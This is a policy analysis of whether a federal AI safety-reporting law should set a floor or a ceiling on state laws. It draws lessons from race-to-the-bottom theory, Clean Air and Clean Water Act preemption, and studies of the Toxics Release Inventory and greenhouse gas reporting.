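The best-known argument for broad national minimums is that states would otherwise race to the bottom, weakening their rules to attract companies until all of them had less protection than their residents wanted. This can happen even when the harm stays inside each state, so if the argument is right, a federal floor should cover local risks as well as those that cross state lines.

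In a simple version of the race, two states each have one developer and a reporting rule worth 5 to their residents after costs. If both keep their rules, each has 5. If only one drops its rule, the other state's developer moves there. The state that gains the developer gives up the 5 from its rule but gains 8 from the move, while the other keeps its 5 but loses 8, leaving it with −3. If both drop their rules, neither developer moves and each state has 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by dropping its rule whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 5.

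*The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) gives child labor as a historical example. Northern industrial states hesitated to tighten their laws in the early twentieth century because factories could move to the South, where children could still work. Congress eventually set federal minimum standards, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941.

Most legal academics accepted this account of environmental law until Revesz challenged it in 1992. He began by comparing states to sellers of ordinary goods. A state in effect sells companies the right to locate within its borders, and the price includes the cost of obeying its rules. He argued that anyone who favors competition among sellers but objects to it among states has to explain the difference.

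He then turned to a 1988 model by Oates and Robert Schwab in which many small jurisdictions compete for capital. New capital raises wages, but residents must give up tax revenue or clean air to attract it. Oates and Schwab showed that each jurisdiction will tax capital just enough to pay for the services the capital uses. It will allow pollution only until residents value a little more clean air as much as the wages it would cost them. These choices are also best for the country as a whole. In effect, the prize of 8 in the example does not exist, because competition forces a state to give up about as much for the last company it attracts as the company is worth.

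Revesz conceded that real states sometimes depart from this model, but pointed out that their rules can end up too strict as well as too lax. A state that taxes capital heavily has a reason to relax its pollution rules too far, since every new factory brings in extra revenue, while a state that subsidizes factories has a reason to make its rules too strict. Nobody had shown that states were more often too lax, so nobody had justified minimum standards across the board. And if Congress did stop competition over pollution, states could compete by weakening worker safety rules instead, then consumer protection, then by cutting taxes, so on his view the race would end only if states lost their autonomy.

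The critics did not try to revive the full original argument. Daniel Esty (1996) replied that states behave strategically, unlike the many small sellers in a competitive market. He also thought it would be better to shift competition from environmental policy, where harm is technically obscure and sometimes irreversible, to areas where officials can compare costs and benefits more easily. Revesz answered that uncertainty does not always make competition more harmful, and that irreversible harm calls for caution from whichever government is in charge.

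Nearly a third of the environmental regulators surveyed by Kirsten Engel (1997) said that their state had changed a standard in response to a less strict one in another state, and somewhat fewer said it had done so in response to a stricter one. A substantial minority of states had relaxed standards to attract industry. Yet other research found that environmental rules have little influence on where companies locate, so Engel concluded that states were giving up protection for almost no benefit. Revesz replied that sellers in healthy markets also adjust their prices to each other's, and that the survey could not show whether the original standards had been too strict. Both replies are fair, but they show only that Engel's evidence was inconclusive, not that states chose well.

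Perhaps the most useful distinction in the debate is Swire's, between whether competition makes rules laxer and whether laxer rules are worse. Revesz could accept that competition makes rules laxer and still think the result efficient. Swire doubted that it was efficient, because the model assumes that officials can weigh every cost and benefit perfectly and at no expense, and that they then do what their citizens want. The first assumption is especially doubtful for AI, because a legislature can count the jobs at a developer's new office but cannot readily count the disasters that a reporting rule helped avert.

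Industry could have too much influence over state governments even if no company could move, so this problem is separate from a race to the bottom among states. It justifies a federal rule only if Congress would resist that influence better than the states. Esty thought it would, because environmental groups can pool their strength in Washington. Revesz suspected the reverse, because large companies already operate nationally while local groups must organize across the whole country. Swire acknowledged that his article had not compared the two levels of government in detail.

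Oates later called his model with Schwab restrictive. It assumes that each jurisdiction is small, ignores how its neighbors will respond, and can choose freely among taxes, and he accepted that its conclusions may not hold otherwise. Frontier AI fits these assumptions badly because it has only a handful of large developers, and a state could gain substantially if even one moved there. Revesz agreed that a company with market power can obtain rules that are too lax.

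But a race to the bottom depends on companies being able to escape a rule by moving. A developer that leaves New York for Texas must still follow New York's reporting law if it offers its models in New York. States may worry about losing offices and data centers to a friendlier government, but the race argument is considerably weaker for a law that applies where a product is offered than for one that regulates a factory. The argument therefore gives only modest support for extending a federal reporting floor to local risks.

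### Why spillovers favor a floor over a ceiling

When the benefits of a safety report go mostly to other states, a state is more likely to require too little than too much. A federal floor corrects that shortfall directly. A ceiling does nothing more to correct it and can make it worse by preventing a willing state from exceeding the national minimum. In the table, the published report is worth 36 to people outside the state that requires it. They would lose that benefit if a ceiling displaced the state's law without requiring an equivalent federal report.

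Buzbee's objection that states cannot correct a mistaken ceiling matters because federal agencies and legislators act slowly, work with incomplete or outdated information, and sometimes fall under the influence of the industries they regulate. A floor also allows injured people to sue, and their lawsuits can bring out evidence that no regulator had requested. When Buzbee wrote in 2007, legislators and agencies had begun to favor ceilings for product approvals, chemical plants and possibly greenhouse gases. Glicksman and Levy (2007) observed that states were increasingly passing strict environmental laws out of frustration with weak federal ones. A ceiling adopted in those circumstances would prevent states from making up for the weak federal laws.

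His argument is incomplete because states can add to a floor that is too low, but they must persuade Congress to change one that is too high, just as they would with a ceiling. In the example of the purely local report, a floor imposes a loss of 6 on a state that does not want it. The risk of such a loss is smallest when Congress limits the floor to matters on which one state's inaction harms other states.

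The strongest argument for a ceiling concerns products made for a national market. If states set different design rules for cars, a manufacturer must build several versions or build every car to the strictest rule. Either way, buyers in states that did not want the rule may pay for it. Revesz accepts that uniform federal standards can be desirable for products with large economies of scale. Some federal rules for cars and pesticides are both a floor and a ceiling. He finds uniformity less compelling for rules about how a company makes its products, since goods made under different rules can still be sold in the same national market.

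Most reporting duties are closer to rules about how a company works than to rules about product design, because they do not require a different model for each state. Suppose a second state requires the same facts on a different form, which costs money to prepare and adds no information. A federal ceiling on state requirements would remove that cost. Substituted compliance, in which the state accepts a report filed under another law, would also remove it and would leave the state free to ask for more.

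The argument for a ceiling would be much stronger against a state law that affected the model itself. If one state required developers to complete a three-month test before releasing a model, a developer would have to delay the nationwide release or withhold the model from that state. If it delayed, people in the other 49 states would wait for a test that their own legislatures had not required.

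## What happened when Congress set minimum environmental standards?

The Clean Air Act sets both a floor and a ceiling. States may limit pollution from factories and power plants more strictly than the federal government does, but they may not set their own emission standards for new cars. The exception is California, which can apply for permission to set its own, and other states can then copy its rules. The Clean Water Act also sets a floor.

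Federal environmental standards are only a partial guide to AI reporting laws because they limit what companies release, which usually costs companies far more than reporting their releases. But the case for a federal reporting floor assumes that governments neglect harm they send across a border, and that some states will exceed a national minimum if Congress lets them. Researchers have measured what state and local governments did under federal environmental limits, and their results bear on both assumptions.

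### A floor for factories and power plants

Section 116 of the Clean Air Act, titled *Retention of State authority* in the U.S. Code, makes federal air pollution limits a floor. States and cities may adopt "any standard or limitation respecting emissions of air pollutants" that is at least as strict as any applicable federal limit or limit in a federally approved state plan. If the federal limit for a type of boiler were 10 units of soot an hour, a state could set a limit of 6 but not 14. A boiler that emitted 8 would then comply with federal law but violate state law. The state would not need permission from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or have to prove that its air was unusually bad.

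Emission limits are usually easy to compare because they are numbers. AI reporting laws are harder to rank, so a floor that displaces weaker laws, as Trahan's revised bill would, needs a way to compare them. The Clean Air Act's rules for cars include a method for comparing standards.

### A ceiling for cars, with one exception

Section 209 of the Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code's *State standards*, forbids states to adopt or enforce emission standards for new vehicles, or to require any approval of a vehicle's emissions before its first sale. Congress enacted the ban in 1967 with an exception for California, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). California already had its own vehicle standards. Random Lengths News' *Court Stops Trump’s EPA From Trying To Kill California’s Clean Air Regulations* (2026) quotes George Murphy,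 a Republican senator from California, as saying at the time that the state asked "only that no roadblocks be put in its path".

Congress treated cars differently from power plants because a power plant stays in one state, while manufacturers sell the same car in every state. Revesz accepts this argument for uniform product rules.

The result was two emission standards for new cars, and *Clearing The Air* (Mondaq, 2026) calls the cars built to them "federal cars" and "California cars". Most states can choose between the two standards but cannot write their own. Under section 177, in the U.S. Code's *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas* (2001), a state with an approved plan for cleaning up its polluted areas may adopt California's standards only if it copies them exactly and does so at least two years before the model year begins. The state also may not make manufacturers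 build a "third vehicle".

Congress could do something similar for AI by letting one state write a stricter rule and the others copy it word for word. That might be a sensible compromise for a rule that affected the model itself, but it is less necessary for reporting duties.

California can ask the EPA to waive the federal ban if the state decides that its standards are at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate", even if they are not stricter on every point. After a public hearing, the EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California's decision was arbitrary, that the state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards are inconsistent with the act, for example because they give manufacturers too little time to develop the technology.

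A reporting floor could use the same kind of comparison. New York could decide that its detailed frameworks and 72-hour deadline made its law more protective overall, even if another clause was weaker than the federal one. A court or federal office could overrule that judgment only if it was unreasonable. This would protect state laws better than a clause-by-clause comparison, but would leave companies with more duplicate filings.

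### The waiver since 2025

The waiver's main weakness is that California must get it from an agency that answers to the president. The EPA has granted more than 50 waivers since the 1960s, according to Mondaq, but it has also refused and revoked waivers. In March 2008, it rejected the state's request to limit greenhouse gases from cars, then granted it the following year (EPA, 2009) after President Obama had ordered a review. The first Trump administration rescinded a later waiver, and the Biden administration reinstated it in 2022.

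In 2025, Congress began to cancel waivers itself. It used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets a simple majority in each house overturn a recent agency rule and stops the agency from issuing a similar rule later. In May, Congress disapproved three California waivers, including one for the state's plan to move new car sales to zero-emission vehicles. President Trump signed the disapprovals in June, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers To Congress* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that waivers were not rules, so the 1996 law did not cover them. California and other states sued, and the case was still pending in September 2026.

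On June 12, 2026, the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, the oldest from 2009. Three were for cars and trucks, and the fourth was for small engines such as those in lawn mowers. California sued ten days later. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell temporarily barred the EPA from treating these four waivers as rules (Beamer, 2026, *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards*). Howell wrote that "the waivers themselves explicitly state that they are not rules". The order does not restore the three waivers that Congress disapproved in 2025.

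Section 116 is harder to undermine in this way, because a state that sets stricter limits on factories than the federal ones needs no waiver that could be revoked. Congress could repeal the section, but that would take an ordinary statute, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate.

The drafters of an AI law face the same choice. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let state attorneys general receive developers' reports only under regulations that the Commerce Department might never issue. A floor like section 116 would let a state get the reports through its own law, whatever the department did.

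### Do governments neglect the harm they export?

The Clean Water Act of 1972 sets federal standards for factories and sewage plants that discharge into rivers, but the EPA authorizes most states to issue the permits and enforce them. States took over this work in different years. Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, used those dates to test whether states took less care of rivers that flowed into other states after taking over. The study used data from 1973 to 1995 and compared water quality at each of 501 monitoring stations before and after the state upstream gained control, so lasting differences between rivers could not explain the result.

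Water quality, measured by an index of five common pollutants, was about 4 percent worse at stations downstream of a state that ran its own permit program. Taking over the program had no detectable effect on a state's own water quality, which suggests that these states were not laxer everywhere.

The effect is fairly small, and the evidence for it is somewhat fragile. When Sigman used yearly averages instead of summer ones, the estimate fell to 2 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Sigman put the environmental cost to downstream households at $17 million in 1983, using a survey of what people would pay for cleaner water. Another estimate from the same survey valued the whole act's benefits at $11 billion a year. Sigman therefore did not consider the finding a strong reason to take permitting away from the states, since local knowledge and flexibility might easily be worth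 more than $17 million.

All these rivers were already subject to federal minimum standards, so the study shows how states can neglect their neighbors even under a floor. The standards left states much discretion over individual permits, and states carried out 81 percent of inspections in 1995. The EPA could in theory take the work back, but when Arkansas refused to impose federal limits on municipal polluters, the EPA's regional office called that option unrealistic.

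A federal AI reporting duty would avoid much of this problem if developers reported directly to a federal office that enforced the duty itself. The problem could return if Congress left enforcement to the states, because a state attorney general has little reason to spend money pursuing a late report about a danger to people elsewhere.

Sigman could not test what happens when a border moves, because American state borders are fixed. In *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017) tested this in Brazil, where the number of counties grew from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. When a county split, the new border often crossed a river that already had monitoring stations. Officials who care mainly about their own residents will tolerate more pollution just before a river leaves the county, so pollution at a station should rise when a new border appears a short way downstream.

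The study found this pattern in 5,989 measurements of biochemical oxygen demand, which is high in water containing a lot of untreated sewage. It rose by about 2 percent for each kilometer closer a station was to the point where the river left the county, and by about 3 percent for each extra border the river crossed. For a typical station, a new border raised it by about 9 percent, from 3.5 to 3.9 milligrams per liter. Water above 4 milligrams per liter is not acceptable for recreation.

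Satellite images of lights at night show that settlements grew more in the downstream parts of counties. This may explain the pattern, because informal settlements often lack proper sewers. Pollutants from soil erosion, which local officials cannot easily shift, did not follow the same pattern, so it is less likely that counties merely happened to split where pollution was already rising.

Brazil also has national minimum standards that counties may exceed, and counties evidently still had enough control over zoning and enforcement to pass pollution downstream. Committees in which upstream and downstream governments negotiate may have helped. While a committee was operating, pollution increased by 0.3 percent per kilometer, compared with 2.1 percent otherwise. But only 23 stations had measurements from such periods, and the difference was not statistically significant.

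In the United States, companies and officials can also send air pollution into other states by choosing where to put a factory. In *How states make their own air pollution somebody else’s problem*, Monogan, Konisky and Woods (2017) compared the locations of 16,211 major air polluters with those of 20,536 facilities that produce hazardous solid waste. Both kinds of facility need transport and nearby towns, but the wind carries only air pollution into the next state. The odds that a facility was an air polluter rather than a waste producer were 22.4 percent lower at the point farthest from a state's downwind border than at the border. The effect was stronger for highly toxic emissions.

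This study covers a single point in time, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the Brazilian study. It also cannot show whether state officials steered polluters toward the border or companies went there because the people they would harm could not vote in the state. Both may have happened. *Gone with the Wind* (Monogan, Konisky and Woods, 2016) reported that the pattern was weaker in states with stronger environmental programs and more pronounced in states that relied heavily on incentives to attract industry.

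In *Downwind and Out*, Morehouse and Rubin (2026) found that coal plants, too, tended to be located where the wind would carry their pollution out of the home county or state. Natural gas plants, which pollute less, did not follow this pattern, as one would expect if coal plants were sited to export pollution. Half of the coal plants' emissions left the state within six hours.

An AI developer cannot shift the danger elsewhere by moving its offices, as a polluter can by locating near a downwind border. California also departed from the simplest prediction of these studies, since it was the first state to require reports from large AI developers even though several of the largest are based there. However, its law, SB 53, required little that the leading companies were not already doing. The pollution studies make it more plausible that state governments will undervalue harm to people outside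 the state, but they cannot show how much this would weaken AI reporting laws.

### When a federal floor misses the harm

Some of the largest cross-border harms have occurred under federal limits. Canary Media's *Study* reports researchers' estimate that fine particles from Ohio's power plants caused 1,028 early deaths, about 800 of them outside Ohio. Ohio received more of this harm than it exported, and emissions from other states caused most of its 1,351 early deaths from power plant particles in 2014.

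One reason is that the main federal air standards specify how clean the air must be in each place, not how much pollution each place may send elsewhere. A plant can use a taller smokestack to improve the air nearby while spreading the same pollution over the next state. Sigman notes Revesz's observation that the Clean Air Act may even encourage this free riding. An earlier version of *Downwind and Out* found that several counties violating federal air standards were receiving substantial pollution from coal plants in counties that met them. A violating county might have to impose costly limits on its own businesses to make up for pollution it could not control.

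The Clean Air Act separately addresses pollution that crosses state lines. A state's plan must prohibit emissions that contribute significantly to another state's failure to meet a federal standard. In 2014, more than 40 years after Congress passed the modern act in 1970, the Supreme Court upheld the EPA's Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, which limited emissions from upwind states.

A national minimum therefore needs to cover the harm that crosses state lines. For AI, it needs to require reporting of the theft of a model's weights even before anyone is hurt. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered theft at that stage, but the state laws do not.

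### What states do when they may go further

A survey of state clean air programs published in 2001 found that a substantial number of states exceeded the EPA's minimum standards in a wide variety of programs. Its statistical analysis suggested that states strengthened their programs in response to what citizens wanted, and that economic pressure did not lead states to weaken them.

Research published in 2007 found that states adjusted their enforcement of the federal air, water and hazardous waste laws in response to how strictly their economic competitors enforced them, but not in the one-sided way expected in a race to the bottom. The findings do not show what states would have done without federal minimums, because the states already had to meet them.

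Many state agencies are not free to exceed those minimums. *Restrictions on the Stringency of State and Local Air Quality Programs*, a 2014 survey by the National Association of Clean Air Agencies, received answers from 43 state agencies, counting the District of Columbia's. Twenty-three said they could not go beyond federal requirements at all or could do so only in special circumstances, such as a significant danger to public health. Most of these restrictions came from the state's own law. Of the 38 agencies that had at least some freedom to go further, 18 did so infrequently or never. City and county agencies had more freedom, with 26 of 29 reporting no such restriction.

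State water regulators face similar limits. Supreme Court decisions in 2001 and 2006 left many wetlands and isolated ponds without clear protection under the Clean Water Act, so states had to decide whether to protect them. The Environmental Law Institute's *State Constraints* (2013) found that 28 states had laws that could stop their agencies from regulating water more strictly than the federal government, or make it harder for them to do so. Thirteen of those states had at least one law that prohibited stricter regulation outright. The total rose to 36 states when it included laws that protect property owners against new regulation.

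The table shows how many states nevertheless protected at least some waters that federal law no longer clearly covered.

| | Protects more waters than federal law requires | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| State law limits what agencies can do | 17 | 19 |
| No such limits | 8 | 7, including the District of Columbia |

About 47 percent of the states with constraints went beyond federal law, compared with 53 percent of those without. One explanation for such a small difference is that the constraints bind agencies and not legislatures, so a legislature that wants to protect a wetland can still pass a new law. The count also groups outright bans with much milder requirements, such as assessing how a rule would affect property values. Only half of all states had filled any of the gap in federal protection, which suggests that many lacked the political will to act, whatever their agencies were allowed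 to do.

An outright state ban on exceeding federal standards can still block state protections. *State Protection of Nonfederal Waters* (McElfish, 2022) describes how North Carolina relied on federal permits to protect most of its wetlands until a 2020 federal rule removed many of them from Clean Water Act coverage. The state's environmental commission then wrote its own permit rule for them. In May 2022, a state review board blocked the rule, citing a 2011 statute that generally barred agencies from adopting environmental rules more restrictive than federal ones on the same subject. The board's staff reasoned that because the federal government had decided not to require a permit for these wetlands, a state permit would be more restrictive.

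One agency in the NACAA survey said that a weak federal rule can be worse than none. All but one of the 43 agencies could act when no federal program existed. If Congress creates a minimal program, an agency whose state forbids it to go beyond federal law may lose power it already had, even though Congress meant to leave that power alone.

AI reporting laws are less exposed to this danger for now because state legislatures wrote the main duties themselves. California, New York and Illinois were also among the eight states in the 2013 study that had no relevant constraints and protected more waters than federal law required. But New York's new AI office can add requirements by regulation, and other states may create similar offices. A legislature that wanted to attract developers could forbid its office to require more than the federal minimum.

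## What did national pollution reporting achieve, and what was left to the states?

Two federal programs make companies report their pollution without making them reduce it, so they resemble AI reporting laws more than emission limits do. The Toxics Release Inventory covers poisonous chemicals, which mostly harm people near the plant. The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers gases that warm the climate equally wherever a plant emits them. Studies of both programs suggest that publishing the figures reduced pollution somewhat, though probably by less than the official totals imply. In both fields, some states have gone further than the federal requirements.

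### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the inventory in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Until then, the United States had no national record of toxic emissions.

A plant must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least 10 full-time employees, and handles more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical in a year. The usual thresholds are 25,000 pounds for a chemical the plant makes, imports or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in some other way, according to EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025). Some persistent toxic chemicals have much lower thresholds. For example, the threshold is 100 pounds for the "forever chemicals" known as PFAS and a tenth of a gram for dioxins. The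 list contains more than 800 chemicals and categories, and more than 20,000 facilities report each year.

By July 1, each plant must report how much of each chemical it released to air, water and land in the previous calendar year, and how it managed the rest of its chemical waste. A senior manager must certify the report. But the plant may use reasonable estimates if it has no suitable measurements, and the statute requires no monitoring beyond what other laws already require (U.S. Code (2017), in the chapter containing the 1986 act). A company can withhold a chemical's name as a trade secret if it discloses the chemical's general class and gives EPA the full details. A governor can obtain those details from EPA.

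EPA may change a reporting threshold, but the new one must still capture "a substantial majority of total releases" of the chemical. The state AI laws use a fixed number, 10^26 operations, with no similar test. If smaller models became dangerous and the number stayed the same, the laws would cover a smaller share of the risk.

### What Congress left to the states

The 1986 act has an unusually clear savings clause. Section 11041 provides that, with one exception, nothing in the chapter shall "preempt any State or local law", and this wording was still in the U.S. Code in 2024. The clause protects state laws whether or not they are stricter than the federal one. Nobody has to rank state laws, which Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require, because a plant must file the federal report regardless and a weak state law cannot reduce what it must disclose. However, a company may have to report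 the same facts twice.

The exception partly solves that problem. Companies must give emergency officials a data sheet describing the hazards of certain chemicals. If a state law enacted after August 1, 1985 requires such a sheet, the sheet must use the federal content and format, but the state can ask for more information on additional pages. An AI law could likewise create one national incident form to which each state could add its own questions. Developers would then not have to describe the same incident in several formats.

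Plants send their annual toxic release reports to both EPA and an official chosen by the governor. A state therefore receives the information without having to pass a law or wait for a federal agency to share it, as it might have had to under the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

Governors can also influence what the inventory covers. If a governor petitions to add a chemical, EPA must add it within 180 days unless the agency begins a rulemaking or explains why the chemical does not qualify. Citizens can petition too, but if EPA fails to respond to them, the chemical is not added automatically. A governor may also ask EPA to require reporting from an otherwise exempt plant in the state.

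Massachusetts used its freedom to pass the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, which requires companies to report how much of a toxic chemical they use, including the amount that leaves in their products. Suppose a factory buys 50,000 pounds of a solvent, loses 2,000 pounds to the air and sells 48,000 pounds in its products. The federal inventory records the 2,000 pounds as a release. The Massachusetts reports also cover the 48,000 pounds, which might expose workers and customers. Companies must also pay a fee and, every two years, prepare a plan for using less of the chemical. A certified planner must approve the plan, but companies do not have to carry it out.

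There is some evidence that planning requirements like this one work. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that those in states with such requirements reduced their reported toxic releases more than plants elsewhere did. The comparison was possible because the federal inventory collected the same kind of information from plants in every state. A federal floor can therefore help researchers judge whether stricter state laws are worthwhile.

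Congress also hoped to learn from the states. The 1986 act required EPA to collect data from states that already tracked chemicals entering and leaving plants, so that the National Academy of Sciences could study whether a national version would be useful. In 1995, President Clinton directed EPA to consider requiring companies nationwide to report their use of toxic chemicals. EPA never adopted the requirement, so more than thirty years after Massachusetts passed its law, information about chemical use still depends on the states.

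### A national duty for mostly local harm

Congress had the inventory cover local pollution as well as pollution that crosses state lines. One reason EPA can list a chemical is that it can cause serious short-term illness at levels likely to occur beyond the plant's boundary, which may be a few hundred feet away. The statute names residents of surrounding communities among those the reports are meant to inform. Home prices suggest that these residents' concern can be local. After EPA extended the inventory to more industries in 1998, news coverage of the new figures lowered home prices near the largest polluters, but only within half a mile.

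This precedent is a reason not to limit a national AI reporting law to risks with large spillovers between states. Information about a harm can be useful in other states even when the harm stays in one. A town in Ohio can judge its chemical plant better if it knows how much similar plants in Texas and Indiana release, and it could not easily compare them if each state collected different figures or none. A national duty to report, for example, errors in AI software that decides who receives welfare benefits could be useful for the same reason.

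The argument has limits, because some toxic chemicals travel between states in air and rivers, so the harm the inventory tracks is not purely local. States could also agree on a common reporting format without a federal mandate. Still, the inventory shows that national reporting of mostly local harm is practical and need not lead to national control over how states deal with that harm.

### Did disclosure reduce toxic pollution?

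Reported toxic releases fell by 43 percent between 1988 and 1999, according to Bui and Mayer's *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports a 54 percent fall between 1998 and 2023, while the economy grew by 74 percent.

These figures do not show that disclosure caused the decline. No national record of releases existed before the inventory, so nobody can check whether releases were already falling. Other laws also changed in the same period, including the Clean Air Act, which Congress strengthened against toxic air pollution in 1990. Researchers have therefore looked for more specific signs that companies were responding to publicity.

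The first data appeared in June 1989. Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. Companies in the inventory also lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day EPA released the figures. Some of the information was evidently new to investors, who may have expected the companies to face lawsuits, cleanup costs or tighter regulation.

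Bui noted in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that existing research consisted mainly of studies of stock returns, which left open whether disclosure had caused the reductions in pollution. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most after the disclosures later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. This is better evidence that publicity changed behavior, although some of these companies might have had an unusually bad year, and their emissions would have fallen anyway.

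Pressure from home buyers seems to have been weaker. Bui and Mayer found that the first disclosures had virtually no effect on house prices in Massachusetts. This is compatible with the price falls after 1998, because an effect limited to homes within half a mile of the largest polluters could disappear in the average for a whole community.

Companies also estimate and report their own releases, and there may be no independent measurements to check those estimates against. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reported figures with readings from EPA's air monitors. They found that when reported emissions fell sharply, the monitor readings did not always fall by a similar amount.

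They also examined the first digits of the numbers. In many naturally occurring datasets, about 30 percent of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. The monitor readings fitted this pattern, but companies' reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests some of those reports were inaccurate.

Neither test proves that companies lied. A monitor also detects pollution from traffic and from businesses too small to report, so the air can stay dirty after a factory has improved. *Essays on Responsible and Sustainable Finance* (2024) cites other research that found limited evidence of over- or underestimation in the inventory. The safer conclusion is that a government should check some reports against an independent source. AI incident reports will be harder to check because no public monitor records what happens inside a developer's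 computers. This strengthens the case for an outside audit like the one in Illinois.

### How a threshold can create a decline

Even accurate reports can give a misleading total. The inventory's thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical a plant handles, and a plant that falls below the threshold can stop reporting its releases. The table gives an invented example of a plant that uses a solvent with a 10,000-pound threshold.

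| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent used | 10,400 pounds | 9,900 pounds |
| Solvent released | 3,000 pounds | 2,850 pounds |
| Release shown in the inventory | 3,000 pounds | 0 |

The plant reduced its releases by 5 percent, but the inventory records a reduction of 100 percent. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear 2008) estimated that such overstatement could explain as much as 40 percent of the reported decline in toxic releases in Massachusetts.

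More recent research still has to allow for the problem. *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026) treats a missing report as a zero in the published data and warns that this does not mean the plant released nothing. According to the paper, the effect on national totals should be limited if the missing releases come mainly from small plants. A limited effect is plausible when a few enormous sources dominate the total, but much less plausible in a study that counts how many plants improved.

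The enormous sources also make changes in the national total hard to interpret. Reported releases fell by 21 percent between 2013 and 2022, and EPA's *Trends in Releases* attributes the largest part of the decline to metal mines putting less waste on land. A mine's waste can change with production and the composition of the ore, regardless of public opinion. The total also adds together pounds of chemicals that differ greatly in toxicity. Borst (2025) reported that it rose from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023.

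Disclosure probably reduced toxic releases, since the companies whose stock fell most in response cut their releases more than their competitors did. But nobody has convincingly separated disclosure's share of the national decline from the effects of regulation and of changes in production and reporting thresholds. Officials should be equally careful when interpreting AI incident reports. If developers report fewer incidents in 2028 than in 2027, they may have become safer or may have started to interpret "incident" more narrowly.

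### The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

Under Oates's theory, greenhouse gases are the clearest case for national reporting. EPA created the reporting program in 2009 under its Clean Air Act power to collect information, and facilities began by reporting their 2010 emissions. The program mainly covers facilities whose annual emissions have the warming effect of at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide. It also covers suppliers of fuels and industrial gases. About 8,200 facilities and suppliers report, and they must use calculation methods that EPA prescribes (Federal Register (2026)). This makes their figures easier to compare than if each company used its own method.

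Sorabh Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 percent after EPA published the data. He attributes the cuts to managers using the data to compare their facilities with similar ones, possibly because they expected future climate laws. A cement plant manager, for example, might discover that competitors burn less fuel per ton of cement.

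If this explanation is right, the benefit of a reporting law depends on how many similar companies it covers. A cement plant in a state with a strict reporting law would learn little if all its competitors were in states without one. AI developers might also learn from each other's safety reports, but there are only a handful of large developers, and California's law already covers them. A federal law would therefore add fewer comparisons for AI than one did for greenhouse gases.

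In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021), Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Liang compared power plants that had to report with plants that did not, before and after the program began. The reporting plants reduced the carbon dioxide they released per unit of electricity by 7 percent relative to the others. The reduction was larger at plants owned by publicly traded companies, as one would expect if investors were reading the reports.

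But some companies owned both kinds of plant, and they shifted emissions toward the plants that did not have to report. Such a shift improves the public figures without helping the climate. It can also make the program look more effective than it was, because it lowers emissions at the reporting plants and raises them at the plants used for comparison. The 7 percent difference is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much less carbon dioxide reached the atmosphere.

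Under the program's rules, a facility usually has to stay below 25,000 tons for five years in a row, or below 15,000 for three, before it can stop reporting. A company therefore cannot drop out because of one slow year, as it can from the toxics inventory. But these rules do not address work that moves from a larger plant to one that was always below the threshold.

AI developers could shift risky work too. A company could not avoid the state laws by putting a model in a small subsidiary, because the laws count affiliates' revenue. But it might still shift dangerous research to a model trained on fewer than 10^26 operations. Requiring covered developers to report serious incidents involving any of their models would give them less reason to do that.

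### EPA's proposal to end greenhouse gas reporting

On September 16, 2025, EPA proposed to permanently end reporting for 46 of the program's 47 source categories. In the remaining category, oil and gas, it would end reporting for local gas distribution and suspend all other reporting until 2034. EPA had not finalized the proposal by late October 2026, so the reporting duty remained in force.

In practice the program had stalled. EPA first moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from March 31 to October 30, 2026. In October, EPA (2026) announced a second delay, to March 10, 2027. According to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026), EPA said it needed more time to consider over 50,000 comments and that its electronic reporting system was not ready. On October 22, two environmental groups sued over the delay.

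Environmentalists opposed the repeal, and so did some businesses, which asked EPA to keep all or part of the program because the data helped them comply with foreign laws or show customers that their products had low emissions. Two senators, Republican Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, urged the agency to withdraw the proposal.

At least nine states have reporting programs that draw on the federal rule. How well each program would survive the rule's repeal depends on how the state refers to the rule, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026).

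| How the state uses the federal rule | States | Likely effect of federal repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts a fixed version or is otherwise protected from changes | California, Colorado, New York, Oregon, Washington | State duty continues |
| Refers to federal methods without fixing a version | New Jersey, with similar risks in Maryland, Massachusetts and Minnesota | Parts of the state rule could become obsolete |
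| Recommends the federal rule as guidance | Hawaii, Maine | State duty continues, but the guidance could go out of date |

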